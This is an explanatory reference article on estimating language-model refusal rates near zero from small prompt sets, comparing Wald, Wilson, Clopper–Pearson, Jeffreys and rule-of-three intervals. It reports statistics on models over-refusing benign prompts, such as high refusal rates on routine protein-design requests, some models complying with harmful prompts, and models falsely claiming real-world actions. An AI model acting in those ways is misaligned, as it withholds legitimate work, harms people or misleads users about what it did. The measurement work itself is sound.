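# Measuring refusal rates near zero with small prompt sets

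## What does a refusal rate measure, and why is it uncertain?

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what the prompt asks. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for hurting someone, and to answer nearly all others. The two aims conflict because a model that reacts to the word "kill" may decline to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. To measure how often a model refuses, evaluators give it a fixed set of n prompts, collect one response to each, label each response as a refusal or not, and count the refusals, k. The refusal rate is k/n, which they usually report as a percentage.

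Whether a high or low refusal rate is good depends on the prompts. Developers want a rate near 100% on harmful prompts and near zero on benign ones. Refusing a prompt that is appropriate to answer is called over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The opposite error is harmful compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats the two as distinct failures that should be measured together, because a bad model can look good on either rate alone.

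The well-known small test *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), for example, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figures of speech and violence in video games. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts, most of them a few words away from a safe prompt. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that each prompt had one fixed response. Three of them labelled the responses by hand, with two labels per response, and settled disagreements by discussion.

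The judge is the person or program that assigns the labels. Cui and colleagues use keyword matching for their full set of 80,000 prompts and GPT-4 for a harder subset. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a rule that compares the opening of each response with a list of stock refusal phrases. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) have three language models vote on the label in *RefusalBench*, a test built from biology research prompts.

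All of these judges depend on a definition of refusal. XSTest separates full refusals from partial ones, such as a response that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time. The phrase-matching rule in *Dialectics of Alignment* would count that response as a refusal because it checks only the opening. Röttger and colleagues found two full and two partial refusals in 250 prompts for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so its rate is 0.8% or 1.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Reclassifying two responses would make little relative difference for a model that refuses a third of the prompts.

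### Where rates near zero arise

Current frontier models often have refusal rates near zero on benign prompts. Anthropic reports over-refusal rates of 0.09% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01% for Claude Fable 5 in its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model's release. The prompts cover sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer, and they span 16 policy areas and seven languages. On the benign child-safety prompts, Fable 5's rate was 0.00%. Older public tests have also become easy for models. Cui and colleagues remark that Llama-3-70b, a 2024 model, properly answers nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts.

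Some models often refuse certain kinds of benign prompts. On the 47 benign prompts in RefusalBench, which ask for routine protein-design work on human proteins, Weidener and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 91.5% for Kimi K2.6 and 76.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Four of the 19 models tested had a refusal rate of 0.0%.

Models with little or no refusal training also score near zero, because they rarely refuse anything. Mistral describes the version of Mistral-7B-Instruct that refused two XSTest prompts as intentionally unmoderated, and it complied with even the most unsafe prompts in the set. *Dialectics of Alignment* reports a refusal rate of 1.33% for base Mistral-7B on 913 benign prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench. Cui and colleagues had built that subset from prompts that several leading models refused. Some models rarely refuse even when they should. Weidener and colleagues wrote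 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse and ran each five times. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 responses.

A model can have a near-zero over-refusal rate because it has good judgement or because it answers anything. Röttger and colleagues wrote their unsafe prompts to distinguish these cases, since a model that always complies gets a perfect score on the safe prompts.

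Models that refuse nearly every harmful prompt have a rate of harmful compliance near zero. In RefusalBench, seven models, including Kimi K2.6, refused all 75 times on the should-refuse prompts. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 100% for Opus 5 on harmful child-safety prompts. This measure is slightly broader than refusal because it also counts safe redirections. The arithmetic below applies to these scores with refusals and non-refusals swapped, so a result of 100 refusals in 100 harmful prompts is as uncertain as 0 in 100 benign ones.

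### The observed rate and the true rate

Two published definitions of the over-refusal rate describe different quantities. *Dialectics of Alignment* defines it as an average over the prompts in the set, which is the observed rate, k/n, and can be computed from the labels. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* describes it as the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt. This is the true rate, p, which an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. Readers mostly want the true rate, but the result is uncertain because evaluators can only estimate it from the observed rate on a finite set of prompts.

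The binomial model connects them. It treats each prompt as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "refusal" with probability p, and it gives the chance of seeing exactly k refusals in n prompts:

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n prompts the model refuses. For k = 0 the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, because the model must not refuse any of the n prompts. If a model's true refusal rate on some kind of benign prompt is 1%, it will refuse one prompt on average in a set of 100, but the chance that it refuses none is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table below gives the same calculation for other true rates.

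| True refusal rate | Chance of 0 refusals in 100 | Chance of exactly 1 | Chance of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2% | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 3% | 5% | 15% | 81% |

On a set of 100 prompts, the model in the top row, which refuses 0.1% of the time, will probably score zero, and a model that refuses 2% of the time can easily score zero too. In a service that receives a million such prompts a day, the first model would refuse about 1,000 of them and the second about 20,000.

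### Why a coin toss is a fair model, and when it stops being one

Prompts are obviously not identical coins. A model may be certain to refuse one and certain to answer the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by splitting the score on a prompt into two parts, s = x + ε. Applied to refusals, s is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers, x is the model's probability of refusing that particular prompt, and ε is the luck of the single response. The variance of s is then the variance of x between prompts plus the average variance within a prompt:

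Var(s) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] = (E[x²] − p²) + (p − E[x²]) = p(1 − p)

The terms in E[x²] cancel, leaving the variance of a coin toss with probability p. So if the evaluator draws fresh prompts at random and takes one response to each, the refusal count has the same distribution whether a model always refuses 1% of prompts and never the others, or refuses every prompt with a 1% chance. If the evaluator runs the same 100 prompts again, the first model will repeat its count exactly, but the second may not.

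The binomial model makes three assumptions. First, the prompts are independent, so given the true refusal rate p, a refusal of one prompt doesn't change the probability of refusing another. Repeated responses to one prompt, or translations of it, violate this assumption. Second, the prompts come from one population with one true rate. Third, the labels are correct. When the true rate is near zero, even rare labelling errors can outnumber the real refusals.

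### What the prompts are a sample of

The assumption about the population is the hardest to defend. If an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from a month of user traffic, the population is that month's traffic and the true rate has a clear meaning. But Cui and colleagues note that randomly sampled natural prompts yield very few refusals, so people who study over-refusal write or select prompts likely to provoke it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of add-on safety defences, finds over-refusal consistently worse on XSTest than on 1,000 safe queries from real users. Neither rate is wrong, because a true rate depends on both the model and the population of prompts, and the two prompt sets represent different populations.

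It is unclear what population a hand-written prompt set represents. Röttger and colleagues wrote the XSTest prompts themselves rather than sampling them from a larger set. They chose ten types, gave each the same weight, and avoided using the same double-meaning word twice, so the set is more evenly spread than a random sample would be. The choice of types can determine the result. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 safe prompts (6.4%), and 13 of those refusals were in a single type, questions about private details of fictional characters. Without that type, its rate would have been 3 in 225 (1.3%). For the hard subset of OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues kept only safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models of the time had refused, so its population is defined by which prompts those since-replaced models refused.

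One option is to estimate the refusal rate only for the prompts on the list, not for the wider population of similar prompts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute, separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The same distinction applies to refusals. If the list is fixed and the temperature is zero, 2 full refusals in 250 is the rate for that list, with no sampling error. If the responses vary from run to run, some uncertainty remains, but less than for the wider population. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, notes that intervals designed for random sampling are conservative, meaning wider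 than necessary, when the target is the fixed list.

Few readers want to know only about the fixed list of prompts, though. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, says people report a benchmark number because they expect it to generalize beyond the particular items. To generalize, Miller assumes that the questions are random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The binomial calculations here rely on the same assumption, which is reasonable but can't be checked for a set like XSTest. The resulting uncertainty is probably best taken as a minimum, because it includes chance variation in which prompts were drawn but not any difference between the prompts written for the set and the prompts users send.

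### Confidence intervals and coverage

A confidence interval uses the reasoning behind the table to give a range of true rates. Roughly, it excludes rates that would make the observed count too improbable. For 0 refusals in 100, the interval includes a true rate of 1% but excludes 10%, since a model with a 10% rate would show no refusals about once in 38,000 evaluations. The upper limit is around 3% or 4%, depending on the formula.

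The "95%" describes how the method performs over many evaluations. If an evaluation were repeated many times, with a fresh set of prompts and a new interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually contain it is the method's coverage. A real model's true rate is unknown, so statisticians check coverage by simulation. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) picked 100 true values at random, simulated 200 evaluations of each at every sample size they tried, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. Some common formulas fall well short of their stated coverage, especially on small sets.

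A model's true refusal rate is fixed, while the 95% interval varies from one evaluation to the next. Bowyer and colleagues point out that reading an interval of 0 to 3% as a 95% probability that this model's true rate is below 3% is a common mistake. A model with a true rate of 4% shows 0 refusals in 100 about 1.7% of the time, and each time the interval misses the true rate. The data can't show whether a given evaluation is one of those cases. To attach a probability to this particular model, an evaluator has to add a view of which rates were likely beforehand, which produces a Bayesian credible interval. Someone who knows that the previous five versions all refused about 5% of similar prompts should draw a different conclusion from 0 in 100 than someone who knows that they refused almost none.

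Some rates inside the 95% confidence interval fit the observed result better than others. With 100 prompts, the chance of observing no refusals is about 90% if the true rate is 0.1%, but about 5% if the true rate is 3%, though both rates may lie within the interval. The 95% confidence level also holds only if the binomial assumptions do. If the judge misses half of all refusals, a larger prompt set will produce a narrower interval around half the true rate.

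## Which interval can be trusted when few or no refusals are observed?

After 0 refusals in 100 prompts, the upper limit on the true refusal rate can be 0%, 2.5%, 3.0%, 3.6%, 3.7% or 4.4%, depending on which common formula the evaluator uses. After 50 refusals in 100, all the two-sided formulas give an upper limit of about 60%. So the choice of formula matters most when refusals are rare, as they are when good models respond to benign prompts.

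### How the Wald interval and the bootstrap fail at zero

The Wald interval, the textbook formula, takes the observed rate p̂ = k/n and extends 1.96 estimated standard errors either way:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96

z is 1.96 because a normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. The standard error depends on the true rate, which is unknown, so the formula uses the observed rate instead. When k = 0, this substitution makes the standard error zero, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the evaluator used 5 prompts or 5,000.

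The Wald interval is also poor at small counts above zero. For one refusal in 100 prompts, it runs from −0.95% to 2.95%. The lower limit is negative whenever the observed rate is above zero but below z²/(n + z²), which is 3.7% for 100 prompts, so it is negative at one, two and three refusals. The upper limit is also too low, so cutting off the negative part doesn't repair the interval. A model with a true rate of 4% has almost a 9% chance of refusing at most one prompt in 100, and the interval misses the true rate in both cases. Bowyer and colleagues show a 20-question test of tool use where some models' error bars vanish and others extend past the possible range.

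Evaluators often use the bootstrap to avoid the normal approximation. They draw n labels at random, with replacement, from the n they observed and compute the new sample's refusal rate. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. If all the observed labels are the same, every new sample has the same refusal rate, so the interval has zero width.

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) compares how four open-weight models respond to 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 English prompts, so each of the 10,000 bootstrap samples contained 100 refusals and the interval had zero width. Dahir reported Wilson intervals of 96% to 100% for those two results and kept the bootstrap for the rest. This was reasonable, but using one method throughout would have been better. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 96 of the same prompts,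 which gives a bootstrap interval of 92% to 99% and a Wilson interval of 90% to 98%.

The bootstrap is still unreliable when only one refusal is observed. With one refusal in 100 prompts, the resampled rates mostly lie between 0 and 3%, so the upper limit is about as low as Wald's. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small evaluations with many kinds of interval and found the bootstrap overconfident in nearly every case. Arawjo advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

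### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. An evaluator considers each candidate true rate p in turn and checks whether the observed rate is plausible if p is correct, using the standard error that p itself implies. Statisticians call this check the score test. A candidate passes if the observed rate is within 1.96 of its standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

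Suppose a model refuses none of 100 prompts. A candidate rate of 1% implies a standard error of about one percentage point, so the observed rate of zero is one standard error away and 1% passes. A candidate rate of 5% implies a standard error of 2.2 points, so 5% fails because zero is 2.3 standard errors away.

The Wilson interval contains every candidate that passes. To find its ends, square both sides and collect the powers of p:

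(n + z²)p² − (2k + z²)p + k²/n ≤ 0

The left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so the inequality holds between its two roots. The quadratic formula gives them:

p = [k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

At k = 0 the square root reduces to z/2, and the term after the ± sign becomes z²/2. The lower limit is then exactly zero and the upper limit is

z²/(n + z²)

If the model refuses none of 100 prompts, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%. If it refuses every prompt, the interval runs from n/(n + z²) to 100%, which is how Dahir got a lower limit of 96%.

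The same formula applies to other small counts. Mistral-7B-Instruct fully refused 2 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. Including its 2 partial refusals changes the interval to 0.6% to 4.0%.

Wilson intervals are not centered on the observed rate. For k refusals in n prompts, the midpoint is (k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), roughly the rate after adding two imaginary refusals and two imaginary answers. For 0 refusals in 100 prompts, the midpoint is 1.8%, but it is not an estimate of the model's refusal rate, since the rate most consistent with the data is still zero.

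### Three alternatives

In 1998, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed keeping the textbook Wald formula but moving its centre to Wilson's midpoint. The evaluator adds z²/2 to the number of refusals and z² to the number of prompts, then applies the formula. The resulting interval always has the same midpoint as the Wilson interval and is never shorter, as Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) note in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. For 0 refusals in 100 prompts, the upper limit is 4.4% and the lower limit is slightly negative. The simplest version adds two refusals and two answers.

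Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson's 1934 interval uses binomial probabilities directly, which is why many people call it exact. The upper limit is the true rate at which the chance of k or fewer refusals is 2.5%. The lower limit is the true rate at which the chance of k or more is 2.5%. When k = 0 the lower limit is zero, and the upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 100 prompts this is 3.6%.

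The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior distribution for the true rate, which is symmetric around 50% and densest near 0 and 100%. After k refusals in n prompts, the updated distribution is Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. When k = 0, Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to zero, because the 2.5th percentile would exclude the lowest rates. For 0 refusals in 100 prompts, the upper limit is about 2.5%.

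These are the 95% limits from each method for the smallest counts in 100 prompts, in per cent:

| Refusals in 100 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Agresti–Coull | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.70 | 0 to 3.62 | −0.74 to 4.44 | 0 to 2.47 |
| 1 | −0.95 to 2.95 | 0.18 to 5.45 | 0.03 to 5.45 | −0.37 to 5.99 | 0.11 to 4.58 |
| 2 | −0.74 to 4.74 | 0.55 to 7.00 | 0.24 to 7.04 | 0.11 to 7.44 | 0.42 to 6.26 |
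| 3 | −0.34 to 6.34 | 1.03 to 8.45 | 0.62 to 8.52 | 0.65 to 8.83 | 0.85 to 7.79 |

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson upper limits are within a tenth of a percentage point of each other in every row. Their lower limits differ much more; with one refusal, Wilson's is seven times Clopper–Pearson's.

The Jeffreys upper limit is too low when no refusals are observed. A model with a true refusal rate of 2.5% will refuse none of 100 prompts about 8% of the time, and the Jeffreys interval will then end just below the true rate. Brown and colleagues correct this by using the Clopper–Pearson upper limit in this case.

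### The rule of three

For a zero count there is an upper limit that needs no software. This one-sided 95% limit is the true rate at which the chance of no refusals, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 100 prompts it gives 3%, and the exact solution is 2.95%. The approximation is always slightly too high, and the error is larger for very small sets. For 20 prompts it gives 15%, when the exact limit is 13.9%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for samples above 30.

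James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In one example, the standard contrast agent, which is injected to make tissue visible in medical images, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, so the new agent could still cause serious reactions twelve times as often as the standard one. If the two agents had the same reaction rate, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Similarly, seeing no refusals from a new model in a few hundred prompts may not show that it refuses less often than an older model, or even rule out that it refuses more often.

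The 3% limit is lower than the 3.6% from Clopper–Pearson because the two calculations allow different chances of error. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of missing on each side. When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero and can't be too high, so the only chance of error left is the 2.5% on the upper side. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a page of a statistics program's manual, notes that the "95%" interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence. The rule of three puts the full 5% on the upper side. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in its derivation gives a limit of about 3.7/n.

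*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) reports both kinds of limit. Zhu and Chang ran a fault detector on 20 simulated components with no planted fault, and it flagged none of them. They report a one-sided upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate and compare it with a tolerance of 20% fixed in advance. For a different count of 0 in 20, they give a two-sided interval with an upper limit of 16.8%. Both limits are below 20%, but only the one-sided limit would meet a 15% tolerance.

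It's therefore best to choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before seeing the count. An evaluator who uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval but switches to the smaller one-sided upper limit whenever the count is zero no longer has guaranteed 95% coverage. On 100 prompts, coverage drops slightly, to about 94%, for a true rate just above 2.95%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that combining several of the rule's upper limits makes the estimate even more conservative. Suppose a model refuses none of 100 benign prompts in each of ten categories. The upper limit for each category is 3%, so the average of the ten limits is also 3%. But pooling all 1,000 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the model's average refusal rate across the categories.

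### What a prior adds when the count is zero

A Bayesian analysis replaces the upper limit with a full distribution of probable refusal rates, and the evaluator has to supply a prior to get it. A Beta(a, b) prior carries the same weight as having already seen a refusals in a + b prompts. After k refusals in n new prompts, the average of the updated distribution is

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

When k = 0, the numerator is a. Testing more prompts increases the denominator and lowers the estimate, but the estimate still depends on the evaluator's prior. Halving a while keeping a + b fixed halves the estimate.

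Many analysts try to stay neutral by using a prior that carries little information. The choice between such priors barely matters when the data contain plenty of refusals and non-refusals. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that it matters a lot when the count is zero. For the 167 patients, a uniform prior gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1.8%, almost the same as the rule of three. Other symmetric priors that statisticians regard as neutral give lower limits, and the limit approaches zero as a and b shrink together toward zero. For 0 refusals in 100 prompts, the upper limit is 2.9% with the uniform prior and 1.9% with the Jeffreys prior.

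Winkler and colleagues also object that every symmetric prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a serious drug reaction. The objection is weaker for refusals in an unfamiliar domain, because a model can refuse most benign prompts of a certain kind, as Kimi K2.6 did in RefusalBench. For a general set of everyday questions, a symmetric prior is as unrealistic as it is for the drug reaction.

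They recommend using what is already known. For the new contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. This prior is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 earlier patients. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average estimate is 0.022% and the one-sided 95% limit is 0.11%, one-sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three. Changing the strength of the prior while keeping its average the same changes the limit considerably but never takes it above 0.4%.

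The same approach can raise the limit for a language model. If earlier versions refused 5% of similar prompts, an evaluator might count that history as 5 refusals in 100 prompts. After 0 refusals in 100 prompts on the new version, the average estimate is 2.5% and the one-sided limit is 4.5%, which is above the 3% given by the rule of three. An evaluator who counts their history as 1 refusal in 1,000 prompts gets an average of 0.09% and a limit of 0.27% from the same new data. These results differ mostly because of the histories, whose relevance is debatable because developers retrain refusal behaviour between versions. A reader who doubts the prior needs to know it to recompute the result.

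Another risk is treating an upper limit as an estimate, as the case that led Winkler and colleagues to the problem shows. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000 for that rate, and using this limit as the rate puts her chance of being ill below 2%. Using the average estimate from an informed prior puts it at about 5%. A limit that is cautious about false positives can therefore understate the chance of illness. An upper limit shows how high a rate could plausibly be, and using it as an estimate in another calculation can make the result too high or too low.

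### How often each interval contains the true rate

The coverage at a chosen true rate near zero is the sum of the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain that rate, so it can be calculated without simulation. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval contains 1% when the model refuses zero, one or two prompts. With three refusals, the interval starts at 1.03%, so it excludes the true rate. The coverage is therefore the probability of two or fewer refusals, which is 92.1%.

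*Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) reports this calculation for four methods and a range of low rates. The table gives the paper's results for 100 prompts, along with the same calculation for a true rate of 0.17%.

| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Agresti–Coull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.17% | 15.6% | 84.4% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
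| 1% | 63.3% | 92.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 97.2% |

When the true refusal rate is 0.1%, the Wald interval excludes it nine times out of ten. The model usually refuses none of the prompts, and the interval then contains only zero.

The Wald interval improves unevenly as prompts are added. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculated that its coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 prompts and then falls to 79.2% at 592. The extra prompt moves the upper limit for a single refusal from just above 0.5% to just below it, so from 592 prompts on, intervals based on one refusal miss the true rate. About 15% of evaluations of that size produce exactly one refusal. Many textbooks allow the Wald interval once the expected number of refusals is at least five, but coverage can still be as low as about 87% even then.

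Bowyer and colleagues report a milder failure in their simulations of single-model evaluations, where the 95% Wald interval has 92.5% coverage at 100 questions. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stay close to 95% coverage even on much smaller sets, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. But they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so on average only one simulated model in a hundred had a true rate below 1%. Their average coverage figures therefore understate how badly the Wald interval does for near-zero refusal rates on benign prompts, and we can't tell from them whether the recommended intervals do well there.

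The Bayesian interval they recommend fails when the true refusal rate is very close to zero. Their code takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the posterior distribution, so 0 refusals in 100 prompts gives an interval from 0.025% to 3.6%, and every other count gives a higher lower limit. If a model's true rate is 0.01%, no possible result on 100 prompts gives an interval that contains it, so the coverage is zero. Setting the lower limit to zero when no refusals are observed solves the problem.

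Arawjo also recommends Wilson for a single yes-or-no rate, and this support is more direct because the simulations cover evaluations of 15 to 100 items. The simulations use both real benchmark outputs and artificial data, and include some cases built to be difficult. Arawjo scores each method on its worst coverage as well as its average.

### Where the Wilson interval is weakest

The 0.17% row in the table is close to the worst case for the Wilson interval. When one prompt in 100 is refused, the interval starts at 0.177%. If the true rate is just below that, only the interval for zero refusals contains it, so coverage is about 84%, the chance of observing no refusals. If the true rate is just above 0.177%, the interval for one refusal contains it too, and coverage rises to almost 99%.

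A larger prompt set moves this dip closer to zero but doesn't remove it. Brown and colleagues show that in large samples, coverage falls to 83.8% at a true rate of about 0.1765/n. With 1,000 prompts, the dip occurs at a true rate just under 0.018%. They fix it by reducing the interval's lower limit for the smallest counts. For one refusal, the new lower limit is 0.051/n, which is 0.05% for 100 prompts. Coverage near zero then tends to exceed 95%.

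The dip matters only for claims that rely on the interval's lower limit. When the true rate is just under 0.177%, every miss happens because the model refused at least one prompt, which put the lower limit above the true rate. The upper limit is still above the true rate in all of these cases, so the dip doesn't matter to an evaluator who wants to know how high a model's over-refusal rate could be. But an evaluator who claims, after a single refusal in 100 prompts, that the true rate is at least 0.18% is relying on the least reliable part of the interval.

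Wilson's upper limits are more dependable. A model with a true refusal rate just above 3.7% (the limit for zero refusals) has a 2.3% chance of showing no refusals in 100 prompts, and one with a rate just above 5.45% (the limit for one refusal) has a 2.5% chance of showing at most one. Both chances are close to the 2.5% that a two-sided 95% interval is meant to allow on each side.

### Guaranteed or average coverage

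Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval should have at least 95% coverage in every case or close to 95% on average. Clopper and Pearson's method guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate and sample size. In their 1998 paper *Approximate is Better than 'Exact' for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, Agresti and Coull argued against treating that guarantee as the standard. They preferred intervals like Wilson's, whose coverage is sometimes above 95% and sometimes below but close to it on average. Brown and colleagues agree with them and call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". McGrath and Burke note that other statisticians still regard it as the gold standard.

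No ordinary method can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate, because the number of refusals is always a whole number. Coverage jumps whenever the true rate crosses an endpoint of one of the possible intervals, so a method whose coverage never falls below 95% must exceed 95% for most true rates. The excess is large near zero. With 100 prompts and a true rate below 3.6%, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is never too low, so the interval can miss only if its lower limit is too high. The method limits the chance of that to 2.5%, so a nominal 95% interval has at least 97.5% coverage at these rates, which are the ones that matter for a model that rarely refuses.

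The argument for guaranteed coverage at every true rate is that an evaluator studies one model with one true rate. Good average coverage over all rates from 0 to 100% is of little use if most current models have true rates on benign prompts near the bottom of that range, where Wilson's coverage can be 84%. This concern applies only to very low rates. According to Brown and colleagues' figures, Wilson's coverage in large samples never falls below about 92% when the expected count is at least one refusal (a true rate of at least 1% on 100 prompts).

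The choice of method makes almost no practical difference to upper limits near zero. For 0 refusals in 100 prompts, the upper limit is 3.7% with the Wilson interval and 3.6% with Clopper–Pearson, which guarantees its coverage. The methods differ more in their lower limits, where Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice for claiming that a model's refusal rate is above some small value. Estimating the difference between two models' refusal rates requires other intervals.

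### Error relative to the size of the rate

McGrath and Burke think intervals for rare events should be judged by their relative margin of error as well as their coverage. The relative margin of error is half the width of the interval divided by the true rate. An interval from 0 to 3.7% contains a true rate of 0.1%, but its upper limit is 37 times that rate. A margin of two percentage points is precise for a rate of 40% but too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.1%.

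With 100 prompts and a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval's expected margin is 2.6 times the rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is 19 times the rate, and Clopper–Pearson's is about the same. McGrath and Burke recommend a margin between 0.1 and 0.5 times the rate, which takes well over a thousand prompts when the true rate is 1%. At such sizes, all four of their intervals, including Wald, perform similarly in many cases, though Wilson still does best overall. On this view, the main problem with 0 refusals in 100 prompts is that 100 prompts are too few to establish whether the rate is nearer 1% or 0.1%, whichever formula is used.

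McGrath and Burke are right about that, but not every evaluator needs to know the order of magnitude. They accept that the intervals for 0 in 100 would be adequate for checking that a rate is below 10%. A developer who accepts over-refusal below 5% can also get an answer from 100 prompts without a refusal, as long as the interval works at zero.

The relative margin is also more useful for planning an evaluation than for describing its result. To choose a sample size with it, the evaluator first has to guess the true rate, and a guess of 1% leads to about a tenth as many prompts as a guess of 0.1%. After the evaluation, the natural estimate of the relative margin divides by the observed rate, so it is undefined when no refusals are observed.

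## How many different refusal rates can a small prompt set tell apart?

A set of 100 prompts has 101 possible scores, from 0% to 100%, but many are too close together to indicate different true rates. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 refusals in 100 prompts ends at 3.7%, and the interval for 7 refusals starts at 3.4%. Two models with the same true rate of 3.5% could produce these scores, so the scores aren't enough to show that the models differ.

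The interval depends only on the number of refusals and the number of prompts, so before testing any model, an evaluator can work out which scores a prompt set will separate. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) tested eight models on 17 scenarios, with 100 sessions for each combination, and counted how often a model falsely claimed to be taking a real-world action, such as calling the police. Because every count is out of 100, the paper lists one Wilson interval for each score instead of one for each of the 136 results. The same intervals apply to refusals. The table has 37 different scores, but you can pick at most six of them (0, 8, 23, 57, 85 and 97, for example) without any two intervals overlapping.

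Whether two of Lee's models look different can depend on a single session. In one scenario on an aircraft, Mistral made a false claim in 7 sessions and Claude in none, and their intervals overlap. In the other, Gemini made one in 8 sessions and Claude in none, and the intervals don't overlap. Lee used the same text in all 100 sessions of a scenario, so the intervals cover only chance variation between responses to one prompt.

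### Counting the levels

The resolution of a prompt set is the largest number of counts that an evaluator can choose without any two of their 95% Wilson intervals overlapping. Each chosen count is a level. A short procedure finds them:

1. Start with k = 0.
2. Take the smallest count whose lower limit is above the upper limit of the last count chosen.
3. Repeat step 2 until no count qualifies.

For 100 prompts, the upper limit for zero refusals is 3.70%. The lower limit is 3.43% for seven refusals and 4.11% for eight, so eight is the second level. Its upper limit is almost exactly 15%, and the first count with a lower limit above that is 22. The full chain is:

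| Refusals in 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.70% |
| 8 | 4.11% to 15.00% |
| 22 | 15.00% to 31.07% |
| 41 | 31.87% to 50.80% |
| 61 | 51.20% to 69.98% |
| 79 | 70.02% to 85.83% |
| 93 | 86.25% to 96.57% |

The chain stops at 93 refusals because that interval ends at 96.57%, and even the interval for 100 refusals starts lower, at 96.30%. So the 101 possible scores contain only seven levels. These figures and the other level counts below are this reference's own calculations from the Wilson formula. The intervals for 8 and 22 refusals almost touch, at 14.998% and 15.001%, but using 23 instead of 22 also gives seven levels.

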